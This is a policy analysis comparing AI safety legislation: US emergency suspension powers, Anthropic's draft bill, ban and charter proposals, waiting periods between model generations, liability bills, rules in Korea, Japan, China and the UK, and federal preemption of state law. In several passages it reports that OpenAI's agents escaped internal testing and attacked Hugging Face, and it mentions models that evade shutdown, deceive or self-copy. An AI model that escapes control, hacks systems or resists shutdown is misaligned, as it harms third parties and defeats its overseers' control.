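The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover everything the developer does with the model or only certain users, purposes or ways of getting access.

The Secretary first issues a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. They must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and argue its case, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. A final order needs a written finding that states the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must also include a technical assessment that applies them.

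Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The order takes effect |
| 4 March | Deadline for the Secretary to send the order to the relevant committees of Congress |
| 11 March | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 10 April | If the developer asked on 11 March, the Secretary must have held the hearing and decided by now |
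| 10 April | The Secretary issues a final order, and the developer can go to court |
| 9 July | The final order lapses, unless the Secretary has renewed it on a new finding |

Without a final order, the provisional one would lapse on 15 April at the latest. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days, but the bill does not limit how many times the Secretary could renew it.

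At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, would also decide the case. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review only a final order, except when the claim is that the law itself is unconstitutional. The court would decide whether the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a test that leaves officials considerable room for judgement.

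A provisional order that lapsed without a final order might therefore never come before a court in the ordinary way. If the suspended model brought in half of the company's $20 billion turnover, a 45-day suspension would cost about $1.2 billion in sales, and the bill provides no compensation for a mistaken order. The developer could apply at any time to have the order removed, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

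The bill does much less to prevent the opposite mistake, where the Secretary wrongly fails to act. An IVO's referral obliges the Secretary only to consider an order, and the bill gives nobody a way to appeal inaction. It would also stop every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on this ground. The Secretary must consult the Commerce official in charge of AI security but does not need that official's agreement, so a political appointee could overrule the government's specialists whether or not they favour restricting a model.

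Willfully violating an order could carry a prison sentence of up to ten years. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, new models trained largely on its output. This would make it harder for the developer to evade a suspension by renaming the model. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not stop an unconnected person from running a copy of openly released weights.

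### Anthropic's draft: persuade a judge first

Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft AI safety bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft as early, private and one of several competing proposals. Under the bill, outside evaluators would regularly review covered developers and notify the Commerce Department of an imminent danger within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

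The judge would need to find a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts does not list chemical weapons among these causes, although California's definition of catastrophic risk includes them.

A judge has less reason than a politician to punish a company that criticises the president, or to protect one that supports him. The developer would also get an independent decision before it lost any revenue. The procedure need not be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But Commerce would have to gather evidence of an unprecedented disaster and explain it to a judge with no special knowledge of AI. A stricter requirement to prove that the danger is near would also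 leave Commerce less time to prevent it.

The draft is also narrower than Anthropic's earlier position. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the government should be able to stop or discourage a model's release if the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, though it also warned against heavy-handed regulation. That standard would cover significant risks that are not near-term. According to Common Dreams (2026), Charlie Bullock, LawAI's senior policy director, said that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it did not attempt to do what the company's leaders publicly recommend.

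### Shutdown switches, bans and charters

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to push for the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to maintain a way to shut down their AI systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. Waiting for an incident makes a wrongful shutdown less likely, but it means the government's power would mainly prevent further catastrophes rather than the first. The company could use the switch earlier, without waiting for a government order.

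Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until the federal government had set up an agency and rules to protect the public. This would remove most of the need to decide case by case whether to stop a model, because an official would not have to prove that a particular model was about to cause a disaster.

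Defining which systems to ban is difficult. The bill's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban might cover existing models, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If a model had to meet all of them, a developer could argue that its model fell just short, and someone would again have to judge the evidence.

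In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Sanders compares AI development to driving towards a cliff, where slowing down is not enough. A mistaken pause could delay medical advances and let a less careful developer take the lead, but if Sanders is right, it may be impossible to correct the mistake of continuing. The bill's supporters would still have to show how a national pause would reduce the danger from models built abroad.

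Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored that bill, reportedly plans another that would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place. It would also impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. The penalties might make an engineer refuse a dangerous instruction, but they could also punish a junior employee for an executive's decision.

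Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, would instead require AI companies to get permission to operate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that her National AI Charter Act, released on 1 October, is a framework and has not been introduced as a bill. Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth at least $1 billion, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

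Requiring an authority's approval before release puts the burden of proof on the developer, as medicines regulation does. If the evidence is unclear, the developer cannot yet release the system. That protects the public when the authority is right to be cautious, but patients, businesses and researchers lose out when it refuses a safe system. The authority could also approve a dangerous one, because nobody has a reliable test for every catastrophic ability.

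Jayapal modelled the scheme on bank charters, but a federal agency grants those, not Congress. Under her framework, a start-up whose value rose from $900 million to $1.1 billion could need a charter from a Congress that was deadlocked or hostile to its owners. The framework also does not define "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses would need a charter.

### A waiting period between generations

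Amodei's essay of 30 November sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. Legislation would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

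According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Amodei, his second principle would let the government block training, internal use or release through a defined administrative process if the risk was unacceptable. This power is broader than the one in Anthropic's draft bill because the danger need not be imminent. The outline does not define unacceptable risk, and most disputes would be about whether a risk met that standard.

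The speed limit would bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Regulators could extend the period, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek newspaper article. Under a 60-day rule, if a model finished training on 1 March, the company could test it and improve its security immediately but could not use it for capability research until 30 April. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

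If each generation of models has to help build the next, a fixed wait limits how many generations a company can build in a year, however quickly the AI works. A 90-day wait allows about four, a 60-day wait about six and a 14-day wait about 26. The company could keep using its older models for research during the wait, so progress would not stop.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Amodei said the wait could grow over time and that the company had also delayed training its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, reaching a decisive level of ability might take six more generations. The waits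 would then add 84 days in total, compared with 540 days under a 90-day rule.

The waiting period has a large advantage over an emergency order because nobody has to predict a catastrophe. If the model turns out to be harmless, the company has lost a few weeks of using it for capability research. But officials would still need to decide when training ended and which work counted as capability research. For example, an engineer might use the model to fix software that the company uses for both customer service and training. Evaluators inside the company could check such cases, but a regulator who saw only quarterly reports could not.

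Other critics doubt that the waiting period would be useful. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were too short and that nothing in the outline would prevent a dramatic acceleration. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so official approval might only make dangerous work look respectable. This objection also applies to Jayapal's tests and the FRONTIER Act's assessments, but it is weaker against the waiting period itself, which does not depend on judging the model's danger.

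Bullock agreed with many of the proposals but predicted that Anthropic would continue to oppose strong laws. To test this, he suggested that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic publicly say whether it supports the bill.

### Making developers pay for harm

Two liability proposals would let courts award damages after a hacking incident without stopping the model. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, and the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would both create rights to sue the operators and developers of AI agents over such incidents, Crowell & Moring reports.

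Unlike fixed fines, damages can grow with the harm. If a developer's AI agents caused $400 million in losses, a court could in principle order it to pay that amount, while a state might collect a $1 million fine. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal records that a short incident report would leave out. If a court gets a case wrong, the losing side can appeal, and the public keeps access to a useful product in the meantime.

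But a victim has to know who caused the harm and be able to afford a long case. No company with $20 billion in turnover could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest risks. The two bills also concern hacking, so they would not help victims of a biological attack.

### Would these powers have prevented the Hugging Face attack?

Emergency powers would probably not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July. The agents escaped during internal testing, and the government was unlikely to halt a test it did not know was dangerous. The Commission's powers may not have applied to the unreleased model. Jayapal's requirement for approval before release would have come too late to prevent the escape.

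Measures that apply before anything goes wrong had the best chance of helping. A rule requiring a risk assessment before internal use might have led OpenAI to strengthen the test environment, and an evaluator inside the company might have asked about the irregular activity in May. A pause on advanced development could have prevented the test, but with much greater drawbacks.

An emergency order would have been more useful after 20 July, once OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. The Secretary could have barred OpenAI from testing the agents' hacking ability without safety filters until it had secured the test environment, and let its other work continue. But under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk to impose even that limited restriction, the same finding needed to suspend a model completely. A lower standard for short, narrow restrictions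 would make more sense. If the government is wrong, stopping one kind of test for two weeks costs a developer little, while shutting down its main product for months could cost it billions.

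## What do South Korea, Japan, China and the United Kingdom require?

South Korea has a binding safety duty for AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, but its fines are very small and mostly suspended for at least a year. Japan's 2025 law relies on companies to cooperate and sets no penalties. China screens public AI services before launch, mainly for unlawful content. The United Kingdom promised in 2024 to regulate the developers of the most powerful models but has not introduced a bill. Its AI Security Institute tests many of those models by agreement with the companies.

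### South Korea: a strong duty with a weak fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes its transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and wider governance duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields. The act left the compute threshold to an enforcement decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* was open for comment from 12 November to 22 December 2025. Two days after comments closed, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry would keep the decree largely as drafted and had rejected calls to suspend the duties.

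The decree classes a system as high-performance AI if its cumulative training compute reaches 10^26 operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). This matches the American threshold, but South Korea does not add a revenue test for heavier duties. The operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, under Article 32 of the act. It must send the results to the ministry, but the article does not require it to publish them or wait for approval before releasing the system.

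Separate duties apply when people use AI for high-impact purposes. They include a plan to protect users, a way for humans to intervene, and records of the safety measures taken. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall under both sets of rules. Suppose a Korean bank screens loan applications with a model that an American company trained using 2 × 10^26 operations. The model passes the compute threshold, and loan screening is a high-impact use. The law firm Shin & Kim explains that the act covers both developers and deployers, but its text says little about how the duties are divided between them. Companies have to look to the decree and the ministry's guidelines for those details.

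The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three grounds for it: failing to tell users that a service relies on AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. Neglecting the Article 32 safety duty is not one of them, so the ministry would first have to order the company to comply and could fine it only for refusing. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover takes in that much in about half a minute, so the order to stop is a much greater power than the fine if the company obeys it.

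For now, the ministry generally defers both investigations and fines, although the duties already apply. It announced a grace period of at least one year, until 22 January 2027 at the earliest, and may extend it depending on international standards and market conditions, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The US International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. An incident like the Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody, might not qualify. Deferring fines gives companies time to learn unfamiliar rules, but deferring investigations is harder to justify for frontier models because the ministry loses a chance to check whether the safety reports it receives are accurate.

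### Japan: cooperation and guidance

Japan's Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology became law on 4 June 2025. Most of its general provisions took effect that day, and the government had three months to bring the rest into force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has chapters on basic measures, a national AI plan and an AI Strategic Headquarters. The Prime Minister leads the headquarters, which coordinates the ministries.

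Most of Japan's AI act sets out duties for the government. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* describes the obligations that Article 7 places on private companies as limited. Businesses that use AI must cooperate with the government's measures, and foreign companies that plan AI business in Japan should take the act into account. The act sets no compute threshold and does not require developers to write a safety framework or report dangerous test results. The Japanese law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) explains that the act imposes no specific regulations or penalties.

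Article 16 requires the government to analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and to give businesses guidance and advice based on what it learns. The government can also issue guidelines that follow international norms, and change those guidelines without a new act. Existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply and carry their own penalties.

Guidance has the most influence on companies that expect to deal with the same ministries for years and want to stay on good terms with them. A foreign developer with few staff in Japan has less reason to follow it, particularly if doing so would delay a release. Japan's approach places little burden on companies, and the government can revise it quickly, but it cannot require access to a model that worries it.

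### China: screening before public release

China's national legislature has passed broad laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Ministries and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can write detailed rules under those laws without a new vote, so they can act much faster than the legislature. The CAC and six other agencies had binding rules for generative AI in force by 15 August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A comprehensive AI law has moved more slowly. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, but it mainly commits the state to support AI research and strengthen risk monitoring.

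The 2023 rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. They require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any public service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. A company applies through the CAC's provincial office and supplies its safety assessment, information about its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials can test the service and ask for changes. The filing works much like a licence, because a company must complete it before offering the service to the public.

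Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service, a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, describes the assessment. For one part of it, the company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers. It must put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A pass rate is a reasonable way to measure how often a chatbot says something unlawful, but it is a poor measure of catastrophic risk because one answer containing working instructions for a weapon could matter more than the other 999.

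The same document tells companies to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making malicious software or biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test or limit for any of these. The 2023 measures have no compute threshold and do not require developers to publish a safety framework or report a loss of control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons at greater length, but it is voluntary guidance.

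The measures also exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company could train a very capable model and use it internally for months before the filing duty applied. Once a service is public, officials can inspect it and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. Penalties come mainly from the broader laws. Where those laws set none, the agencies can issue a warning or order corrections, or suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

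### The United Kingdom: a promised bill and voluntary tests

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Some 20 months later, Computer Weekly's opinion piece *The upcoming King's Speech* complained that there was still no bill or consultation, although a draft had been due by the end of 2024.

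The United Kingdom has no training threshold, safety framework requirement or penalty specifically for frontier developers. Existing regulators apply general laws on data protection, equality and consumer rights, mostly to the organisations that use AI.

The UK government learns about new models mainly through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it founded in 2023. Under voluntary agreements, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others let AISI examine models before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that no other country except the United States has access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He also said that Britain could legislate if the voluntary arrangements stopped giving enough protection.

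That access was interrupted in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining such models. By 12 October AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law requiring access might not have prevented the interruption, because an American developer could then have faced contradictory orders from London and Washington. But the law would have given Britain something to negotiate with, such as the power to keep an untested model off its market.

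Committees in the UK Parliament want an AI law. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), published on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights points out that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks. The committee proposed a bill covering every stage from design to use. The bill would ban some uses, require prior approval for other systems with a high risk of harming human rights, and create a single independent body that could set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. The proposal is much broader than the frontier bill Labour promised, since it would also cover ordinary companies whose software makes unfair decisions about people.

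In its reply on 20 November, the government said it would keep the current framework under review but did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal basis for AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

Two days before that reply, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a plan aimed more directly at frontier developers. It warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that a new regulator could require independent checks of safety claims,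 pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit deployment. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and AISI would supply technical evidence but remain separate from the regulator. This separation might help AISI maintain its working relationship with developers, although companies could become more guarded once its findings could lead to a ban.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on common principles before Britain passes a national law, and that there is no timetable for an AI bill. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the compact's four aims: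 human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. These are policy principles without legislative text. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

Burnham has a reasonable case for working internationally, because most leading developers are based in the United States and China. But the G20 summit is not until November 2027, more than three years after the King's Speech, and he accepted that governments might have to start applying safeguards sooner. The Commons committee argued that seeking an international agreement must not delay protection at home. The EU already regulates American developers that sell in its market. Britain could do the same without a treaty, though its smaller market gives it less bargaining power.

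Two bills already before Parliament touch on the subject. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October, would require providers of essential services, among others, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan has promised amendments on loss of control and near misses. But in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said that the plans put no obligation on AI developers and that incident reporting might apply only to victims. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital might have to report the attack but the agent's developer might not.

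The other, a private member's bill from Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, would prohibit artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to progress far without government support.

### What each government can learn and compel

| | What it can learn before release | What it can compel |
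|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Results of risk management for systems at or above 10^26 operations; no fixed link to the release date | Orders to stop or correct a violation, then a fine of up to 30 million won; mostly on hold during the grace period |
| Japan | What companies choose to share | Cooperation, with no penalty for refusing |
| China | Safety assessment, data sources and test questions for public services that need a filing | Completion of the filing before launch; later inspection, correction or suspension |
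| United Kingdom | AISI's own test results, where the developer agrees | Nothing specific to frontier models; general laws on the use of AI |

Britain has the weakest powers of the governments in this table, but it may know the most about models' dangerous abilities. If a new model could plan a serious cyberattack, AISI might discover this in its own tests, but Britain could only ask the developer to delay the release. China could hold back a public chatbot built on the model, but its standard questions might not reveal the danger. South Korea would be entitled to the developer's account of the risk, but would have to rely on that account unless it investigated.

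## Should national law in the United States replace state law?

Congress can override state AI laws but has not done so. Proposals to override them have become narrower since July 2025, when the Senate rejected a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. On 19 November 2026, members of the House published two outlines that would set national minimum rules for frontier developers and let states keep stricter ones. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so a law that overrides state rules without replacing them is unlikely to pass. But any strong federal law will also need Republican votes and probably President Trump's signature.

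### Floors and ceilings

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over state law. Congress can specify which state rules it displaces. If it doesn't, a court may still set aside a state rule when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

A statute that displaces state law can act as a ceiling or a floor. Suppose Congress gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while one state allows 24 hours and another allows 15 days. A federal ceiling would cancel the 24-hour rule, while a federal floor would leave it in place and displace only the 15-day rule.

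### The moratorium and Executive Order 14365

In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. The moratorium contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The White House then tried to reduce state regulation without a statute. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the share of a federal broadband programme's money that is not used to build networks.

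The order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, for instance by burdening trade between states too heavily. Congress has passed no safety statute for frontier AI, so there is little federal law for SB 53 or the RAISE Act to conflict with. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued since the order came out that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

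Federal agencies face the same limit. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement, under which federal law would displace state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. Even if the Commission adopts the statement, courts will have to decide whether the statement is legally correct.

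The administration can discourage state laws without winning in court. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it with a milder one in May before any judge had ruled. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI law similar to California's. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Neither case proves that federal pressure decided the outcome, but a legislature that expects a lawsuit or a loss of grants has a reason to hold back.

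On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework has no legal force. By asking Congress to act, the White House implicitly admitted that properly overriding state law requires a statute.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Section 121 would have displaced any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. According to Trahan's office, it would have left in place laws on the use or deployment of AI, laws that apply to businesses in general, and the right to sue for damages under common law.

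Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reported that a document from Trahan's office listed the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the draft would have "federalized". The document also listed California's law on documenting training data and part of its law on watermarking.

Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal duties in return, such as publishing safety frameworks, reporting incidents within 15 days and undergoing outside assessments twice a year. It also protected whistleblowers, including independent contractors, and let those who suffered retaliation recover double their lost pay. The FRONTIER Act omitted that protection.

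The freeze would have ended after three years, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the federal transparency and audit duties would have expired then too. If Congress had failed to renew them, developers would have gone back to state law. By then, they might have spent much of the three years waiting for the government to license assessors.

The Business Software Alliance and another technology trade group supported the draft, while unions and consumer groups attacked the preemption clause. The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because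 its preemption was so sweeping (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills, and the frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act. Its section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. This is much narrower than the June clause. For example, California's training-data law would probably survive because most of its requirements are unrelated to catastrophic risk. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive too.

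As worded, section 9 would not stop a state from passing a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases like the one in SB 1047, because such a ban need not involve disclosure, audits or reports. But developers would probably argue that Congress meant to keep states out of release decisions altogether.

The bill does not define "new", so it is unclear whether existing state laws would remain in force. If "new" means duties that states create after the federal law passes, the three frontier laws would remain. If it means duties beyond the federal ones, states could keep only rules that match the federal ones. The July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the clause more broadly, as aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A court would give more weight to the text than to a sponsor's summary, but the text also bars states from "enforcing" such laws, which suggests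 that Congress meant to include existing ones.

Section 9 would also limit states in areas where the federal bill imposes no duty. The bill requires reports only about frontier models, but the preemption clause in the U.S. House of Representatives text covers safety incidents involving any AI model. If thieves stole the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the bill would not require the developer to report the theft, and a state could not require a report either.

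The timing could also leave the largest developers free of both state and federal framework duties for a year. Suppose a bill with this wording became law on 1 March 2027. Section 9 has no delayed start, so California might have to stop enforcing its framework duty that day. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and developers would not need a federal framework until 1 March 2028.

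The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which studies AI auditing, welcomed the July bill as the strongest federal proposal to date. But in a statement on Capitol Releases, it asked Congress not to displace state laws until their federal replacements are ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the main requirements in OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal system, including audits and comparable transparency reports, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A fixed date for preemption would be risky because nobody knows how long those methods will take to develop.

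### The two outlines of 19 November

Trahan's outline would turn section 9 into a federal minimum that states could exceed. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

His absence matters because the prospect of a uniform national standard helped attract Republicans to the project. When Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, backed the June draft, she warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. A federal floor does not provide that uniformity, because states can still set stricter rules.

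On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work. It would also provide for outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

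Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Maloy's support shows that at least one Republican will accept a floor, and the White House had opposed her state's own frontier bill nine months earlier. The sponsors are still drafting the bill and asking experts for advice. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a separate bill, also called the SAFE AI Act, which Crowell & Moring describes as a process for testing and verifying models under the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

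A federal floor requires someone to decide whether state or federal law is more protective, which can be difficult. The Illinois audit covers more of a developer's duties than the one in the July FRONTIER Act, but the federal auditor would have firmer rights of access. A court that compared the two audits as a whole could find either one more protective. If Congress instead let states keep any duty that a company can fulfil alongside the federal ones, judges would rarely have to make this comparison.

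### Would Illinois's audit duty survive?

The table applies each proposal to the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 1 January 2028.

| Proposal | Legal status | Would the audits survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Removed by the Senate, July 2025 | Probably not until 2035 |
| Executive Order 14365 | In force | Yes, unless a court strikes them down; Illinois could lose some broadband money |
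| White House framework | Recommendation to Congress | Yes |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | No, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9 | Introduced bill | Probably not, but the word "new" leaves room for argument |
| Trahan's revision | Outline without bill text | Probably, at least where Illinois requires more |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline without bill text | Probably, on the same condition |

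Losing the Illinois audits would not always leave the public less protected. The Great American AI Act would have replaced them with more frequent assessments that also judged whether a company's framework was good enough. If it had become law in March 2027, Illinois would have lost its first two years of audits, but the country might have gained better ones. Under the moratorium, nothing would have replaced the Illinois audits.

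### One rulebook or several?

The sponsors' main argument for a single standard is that a patchwork of state rules burdens companies without making anyone safer. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan presented the question as how the country will govern AI, not whether it will. There is also a democratic argument for a single standard, since voters in the other 49 states have no say when California sets the rules for a model used nationwide.

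The federal government could also hire better specialists than most states. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The federal government could also draw on classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks, which a state emergency office generally cannot. A national law would give every state's attorney general a role. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presented the June draft as turning the leading state rules into nationwide standards.

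Defenders of state authority point out that the states have acted and Congress has not. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the three-year freeze to challenge other state laws in court. This worry is realistic because the boundary between developing a model and deploying it is unclear. For example, a rule on how a chatbot treats teenagers could force its developer to retrain the model.

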